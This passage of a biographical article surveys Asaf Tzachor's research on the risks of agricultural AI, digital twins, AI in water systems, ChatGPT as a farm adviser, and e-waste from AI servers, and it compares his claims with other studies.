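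The paper's most distinctive proposal is the digital sandbox, a supervised, low-risk site where people test farm AI before wide release. Friendly hackers could look for security holes, and developers could share anonymised records of failures. Governments could offer public land and temporary exemptions from regulation. One of the paper's examples is Hands Free Hectare, a project at Harper Adams University in England that tests autonomous farm machinery.

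A sandbox would probably catch a model that over-fertilises its test field, if the trial lasted long enough for the effects to show in the soil. It is less suited to the risks of scale, because a few fields cannot reproduce the effects of thousands of farms following the same model at once, or of using a model on soils where it was never tested. The paper also calls for a staged rollout after the sandbox, which would help if each stage were long enough. Limiting how much land may depend on one model would address the risk of many farms failing together more directly, but the paper does not propose this.

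### "No-one seems to have asked"

In the Cambridge press release, Tzachor said that "no-one seems to have asked" whether the rapid deployment of agricultural AI carried any risks. FoodNavigator's *Risks of using AI to grow our food ‘poorly understood’ and ‘under-appreciated’* (2022) reported the warnings to the food trade in similar terms.

Others had already asked these questions, and the paper cites some of them. It cites Klerkx, Jakku and Labarthe (2019), *A review of social science on digital agriculture, smart farming and agriculture 4.0*, on how digital tools affect farmers' work and identity. On hacking, it cites Sontowski and colleagues (2020), *Cyber Attacks on Smart Farming Infrastructure*, who described how attackers could take control of the data passing to and from field sensors and autonomous vehicles. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also produced a 14-page guide for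 farmers in 2020, according to TechHQ's *Cyber threats facing agriculture*. The paper's remedy had a precedent too, in *Agriculture 4.0*, an earlier article on responsible innovation in smart farming that the paper doesn't cite.

The most awkward case is the study by Galaz and colleagues, because Brian King co-wrote both it and Tzachor's paper. It went online in September 2021, after Tzachor and his co-authors had submitted their paper but more than three months before the journal accepted it. It covers most of the same topics, namely biased data, unequal access, cascading failures and cyberattacks, and the Stockholm Resilience Centre (2021) publicised it with farming as the leading example. It is also more precise in places. For example, it distinguishes a model trained on poor data from a good model used in the wrong setting, such as one moved from a large industrial farm to a small one.

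Tzachor and his colleagues say only that the risks are "poorly understood and under-appreciated", and that milder claim is fair. Galaz and colleagues also thought that few people had explored the risks in depth. Sparrow, Howard and Degeling (2021) independently reached the same view in *Managing the risks of artificial intelligence in agriculture*, a survey that appeared online one day after Tzachor's paper. They suggest that the risks are neglected because companies have strong incentives to pursue the benefits of AI, while avoiding the risks may mean acting for the common good at private cost. Tzachor's paper added a fuller set of remedies and its CGIAR authors' knowledge of poor farmers' data.

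Evidence from 2025 supports the security warning more than the rest. In a conference paper on farm cybersecurity, Freyhof and colleagues (2025) conclude from earlier research that farmers' new technologies bring security problems, and they still cite Sontowski and colleagues on attacks on farm networks. This evidence concerns connected equipment, whether or not it uses AI, and does not show whether a shared model could ruin a region's soil. To test that, researchers would need to know how many growers take their fertiliser advice from the same model, and how often they follow it.

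## Reichman University and the later research

Tzachor moved from Cambridge to Reichman University gradually, and for several years he belonged to both. In February 2021 he listed only Cambridge as his affiliation on Tzachor, Rozen and colleagues' *Photosynthetically Controlled Spirulina, but Not Solar Spirulina, Inhibits TNF-α Secretion* (2021), a laboratory study of an algae extract. His monographs from that year list both institutions, as does the farming paper of February 2022. By August 2022 CSER was calling him an "affiliate" in its notice of Tzachor, Sabri and colleagues' *Potential and limitations of digital twins to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals* (2022). In late 2024 he listed Reichman before CSER on Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* (2024).

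A sponsored article in the newspaper Haaretz in May 2024 gives an earlier date. Wendy Elliman, who wrote *Sustainability* in partnership with the university, says he joined "four and a half years ago, as Covid raged". That would be late 2019, before the pandemic, when he had only just started at CSER. The printed affiliations suggest he joined in about 2021, allowing for the months journals take to publish.

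### Running a school

Tzachor became Acting Dean of the School of Sustainability on 1 October 2023 and held the post until 2025. According to Reichman University, he oversaw 275 students and more than 30 academic staff, and raised large donations. He is now Vice Dean. (CSER's page also calls him an Associate Professor for Sustainability, a rank that the university's own page does not give.)

Tzachor founded two programmes at Reichman University. The Aviram Sustainability and Climate Program, funded by the investor Ziv Aviram and his family, is a one-year honours course for 20 undergraduates. Elliman describes students who have already raised money for their own ventures, including one that turns farm waste into energy. The Yannay Institute for Energy Security supports research on energy technology and supply chains. The university's Hebrew profile also credits Tzachor with setting up teaching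 and research partnerships in China and Singapore, and much of his recent work has Chinese co-authors.

Tzachor added courses on AI and sustainability, on supply chains, and on the circular economy, in which manufacturers reuse materials instead of throwing them away. In 2023–24 the school also held master classes on AI as a tool for farming and environmental management. He seems to teach AI mostly as something useful. He was more worried about it in his research from the same years, though that research began with a fairly hopeful subject.

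### Digital twins

A digital twin is a computer model that is regularly updated with data from the real system it represents. In a greenhouse, sensors could send the model temperature and soil moisture readings every few minutes. The grower could reduce the watering in the model and look at the predicted harvest before deciding whether to try it on the plants. Tzachor had already wanted to use system dynamics to show how a country's stocks of capital affect each other. A digital twin is a similar kind of model that uses live data, and it may or may not use AI.

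He and Richards worked on three papers about digital twins in 2022 and 2023. In the broadest, Tzachor, Sabri and colleagues asked how far twins could help countries meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets for 2030. They thought twins could make cities and industries less wasteful and let engineers test clean technology safely. They also warned that twins have critical limitations when used to model systems that involve people as well as machines.

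One of their illustrations, which the University of Cambridge's *Digital Twins* reproduces, is a digital twin of Melbourne that shows how people travel. Planners could use it to see that few residents of a suburb take the bus. Whether residents would take the bus if it ran more often depends on their working hours, their habits and how safe they feel at the stop, and sensors don't measure any of these.

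Tzachor, Richards and Jeen (2022), in *Transforming agrifood production systems and supply chains with digital twins*, applied the idea to six typical steps of a food supply chain. They hoped that twins would cut emissions, waste and malnutrition, but wrote that the potential was "yet to be realized" and set out the main barriers. Tzachor, Hendel and Richards (2023), in *Digital twins*, proposed using twins of the ocean to track overfishing and pollution and to assess marine geoengineering, which means altering the ocean on a large scale to counter climate change. A twin depends on measurements of the real system, and nobody has measurements of an ocean after large-scale geoengineering. The model would therefore be least reliable for assessing geoengineering, even though people would most want its help there, because a failed experiment in a model does not harm marine life.

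### AI in water systems

Richards, Tzachor, Shahar Avin and R. Fenner wrote the next AI paper, *Rewards, risks and responsible deployment of artificial intelligence in water systems* (2023), which returned to the dangers of AI, this time in drinking water and sewage systems. About a quarter of the world's people lack clean water and about half lack sanitation services. The four thought AI could help manage river catchments, design treatment plants, and run and repair pipe networks. They also feared that a design error, malfunction or cyberattack could compromise a whole system, and that the failure could spread to energy and food.

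This argument is close to the farming paper's, but it fits water better. That paper's example of a regional crop failure depended on many separate farms following the same faulty model, and there was little evidence that they do. A city's households already share a treatment plant, so if software there gets the chlorine dose wrong, every home on the network receives the wrongly dosed water.

Richards and her co-authors recommended fixing gaps in basic infrastructure and digital skills, and building institutional, software and hardware safeguards to make AI trustworthy. They also proposed a framework for comparing the benefits and risks of each use, so that utilities could start with the best ones. Leak-detection software would presumably do well in such a comparison, because a false alarm only wastes a repair crew's afternoon. Automatic chlorine dosing would need much stronger safeguards.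 The advice on infrastructure matters most to people without clean water, because software can't help where there are no pipes.

### Chatbots as farm advisers

After ChatGPT came out, Tzachor brought together a team to find out whether it could do some of the work of agricultural extension. Devare and King, from the farming paper, joined him again, as did Richards, and several other members worked at CGIAR's research centres. Tzachor, Devare and colleagues published their results as *Large language models and agricultural extension services* in *Nature Food* in November 2023.

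Extension agents often struggle to reach remote farms because of bad roads, poor communications and language barriers, and many agencies can't keep their material up to date. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could turn a technical report into plain language and fit the advice to one farmer's problem. The researchers tested this with questions about growing cassava in Nigeria and about the fall armyworm, a pest that destroys maize. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Reichman University's release, *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises* (2024).

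According to the release, ChatGPT gave ambiguous advice on pesticides for armyworm and got the timing of a cassava herbicide wrong, an error that would damage the crop and lead to food crises if farmers followed the advice. Three of the co-authors, Koo, Devare and King, gave a milder account in *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?* They wrote that the answers about weeds were too generic, for example leaving out what to do at each stage of growth, or recommended products that a smallholder might not be able to afford. They called the answers "not technically inaccurate, but not particularly helpful".

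Both accounts may describe the same answers. Advice to spray that doesn't mention the crop's age is vague, and a farmer who follows it when the plants are the wrong age can lose the crop. The talk of food crises still goes well beyond the evidence from what Koo and colleagues themselves call a "quick experiment", since a crisis would require a great many farmers to act on the same bad advice. Each side also had some reason for its tone, since a university wants its research noticed, and Koo and King lead digital projects at CGIAR.

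Tzachor said in the release that many people had already warned of errors, and that the fundamental problem was the lack of any safeguards, with "no accountability for the consequences of incorrect use". He and his co-authors proposed an idealised design process that keeps human experts involved. Koo and colleagues also wanted researchers to open up farm data and local knowledge, designers to work from farmers' needs, and farmers to learn what the models can't do.

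OpenAI has since replaced both models with far more capable ones, so the mistakes of 2023 are a poor guide to what a farmer would get today. Services built for farmers have changed too. Most now have extension agents or agronomists check the answers before farmers see them, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. The paper recommended roughly this, though it may not have influenced the change. These checks don't help growers who ask a general chatbot directly, and those growers still have to tell even a better model how old the crop is and how much they can spend on herbicide. Many growers have no other adviser, so the useful comparison is between their harvests with the chatbot and without it.

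### Waste from AI hardware

Tzachor's 2024 paper dealt with the electronic waste that generative AI creates. This harm differs from the harm a chatbot does when it gives a cassava grower bad advice, because the servers wear out however good the advice is. More testing or oversight of the answers would not prevent it. Peng Wang and Ling-Yu Zhang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work, with Tzachor and Wei-Qiang Chen as corresponding authors, according to the Institute of Urban Environment's *Generative AI is creating looming e-waste challenges* (2024).

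Wang and colleagues first estimated how much computing large language models would need for training and for answering users, in scenarios ranging from conservative to aggressive growth. From that they calculated the number of servers required, the weight of the hardware in tonnes, and the electronic waste it would become at the end of its life. They used Nvidia's DGX H100 as the standard server, as Science Media Centre Spain's *Generative AI expansion could create up to five million tonnes of e-waste* reports, and assumed that a server lasts three years.

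They projected a total of 1.2 to 5.0 million tonnes of waste between 2020 and 2030. The yearly amount would rise from 2,600 tonnes in 2023 to between 400,000 and 2.5 million in 2030. In its release, the institute calls this a potential thousandfold increase, which is about right for the top of the range, but the low end is about a 150-fold increase. The world throws away roughly 62 million tonnes of electronics a year, so even the highest yearly figure would add about 4 per cent. The waste can contain lead and chromium. Most e-waste ends up in landfills or at unofficial recycling sites, where workers risk their health to recover metals.

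A later estimate by the data scientist Alex de Vries-Gao is much lower. He expects AI servers to produce 131,000 to 224,800 tonnes of e-waste a year by 2030, according to VU Amsterdam's *New estimate of AI e-waste* (2026). The estimates differ, according to Daoud's *Study cuts projected AI server e-waste by 90%* (2026), because de Vries-Gao worked from the number of advanced chips that the manufacturer TSMC can package, while Wang and colleagues worked from demand. He also assumed that servers last four to six years and accounted for AI programs that share machines with other software.

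The 90 per cent in Daoud's headline compares the new estimate with the most aggressive scenario. The new estimate is 44 to 67 per cent lower than the most conservative scenario. De Vries-Gao's method is still better, because companies can't discard servers that could not be built. His figure could be too low if chip packaging expands faster than he expects, and he complains that companies publish too little about their servers for anyone to check.

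The assumed lifespan of servers can greatly change the estimate of annual waste. If companies bought 100,000 tonnes of servers in 2025 and doubled their purchases every year, a three-year lifespan would mean 400,000 tonnes of waste in 2030, the amount bought in 2027. With a five-year lifespan, the waste in 2030 would be only the 100,000 tonnes bought in 2025. Much of that reduction is a delay, because the servers bought in 2027 would become waste in 2032.

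That also affects how to read the paper's most hopeful result, that longer use, reuse of parts and better design could together prevent 16 to 86 per cent of the waste. Scientific American's *Generative AI Is Poised to Worsen the E-Waste Crisis* attributes a 42 per cent cut to reuse and refurbishment. Someone has to identify a part before it can be reused, and software is still unreliable at this. Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *E-Waste-Bench*, trained an image-recognition model on photographs of data-centre hardware. It correctly identified 64.3 per cent of their test images, but only 42.1 per cent of those from marketplaces and auctions, which are the closest to hardware leaving service.

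More efficient chips and algorithms may not reduce the waste either. The researchers told Scientific American that technical advances could make AI cheaper and so increase the number of machines in use. Tzachor's monographs describe the same honey trap with sand. Shaolei Ren, a computer engineer at the University of California, Riverside, who had no part in the study, told the magazine that "we might want these companies to slow down a bit". Wang said his team did not want to impede the technology. In Physics World's *Generative AI has an electronic waste problem, researchers warn*, Tzachor suggested modular hardware that is easier to upgrade, and rules that make producers responsible for what happens to their products.

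### Materials, cables and food failures

The e-waste study belongs to industrial ecology, which traces how materials and energy move through an economy. Tzachor co-wrote a 2025 review of research that combines this field with AI, *The evolution of research at the intersection of industrial ecology and artificial intelligence*. Of the 14 papers from 2025 and 2026 on Reichman University's selected list, it is the only one with AI in its title. Nine of the 14 have a co-author named H. Wang, apparently always Heming Wang, and four of those nine are about batteries, critical minerals or the water used to make materials.

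Some of this work goes back to questions Tzachor had asked before he wrote about AI. In his monographs he had considered whether anything could replace a country's natural sand. In 2024 he and Heming Wang published a paper on the growth of China's supply of one substitute, manufactured sand, which producers make by crushing rock. In 2025 he wrote alone about alternatives to submarine cables, which he, Mani and Cole had counted among the world economy's weak points in their volcano paper.

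*It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures*, another 2025 paper, returns directly to his subject at CSER. N. J. Wescombe is the first author. David Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed everyone after a disaster such as a nuclear winter, is a co-author. A sudden failure of the world's food supply fits the usual meaning of catastrophic risk better than the everyday hunger Tzachor wrote about in 2019.

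The university lists four papers by Tzachor from 2026. They cover China's lithium-ion batteries, the greenhouse gas emissions of more than 700 infrastructure projects in China's Belt and Road Initiative, and two uses of spirulina, as cattle feed and as a source of food colouring. He seems to have made no new public statement about AI in 2025 or 2026. Scientific American printed its article on the e-waste study in a special edition dated March 2025, but his comments in it were about the 2024 findings.
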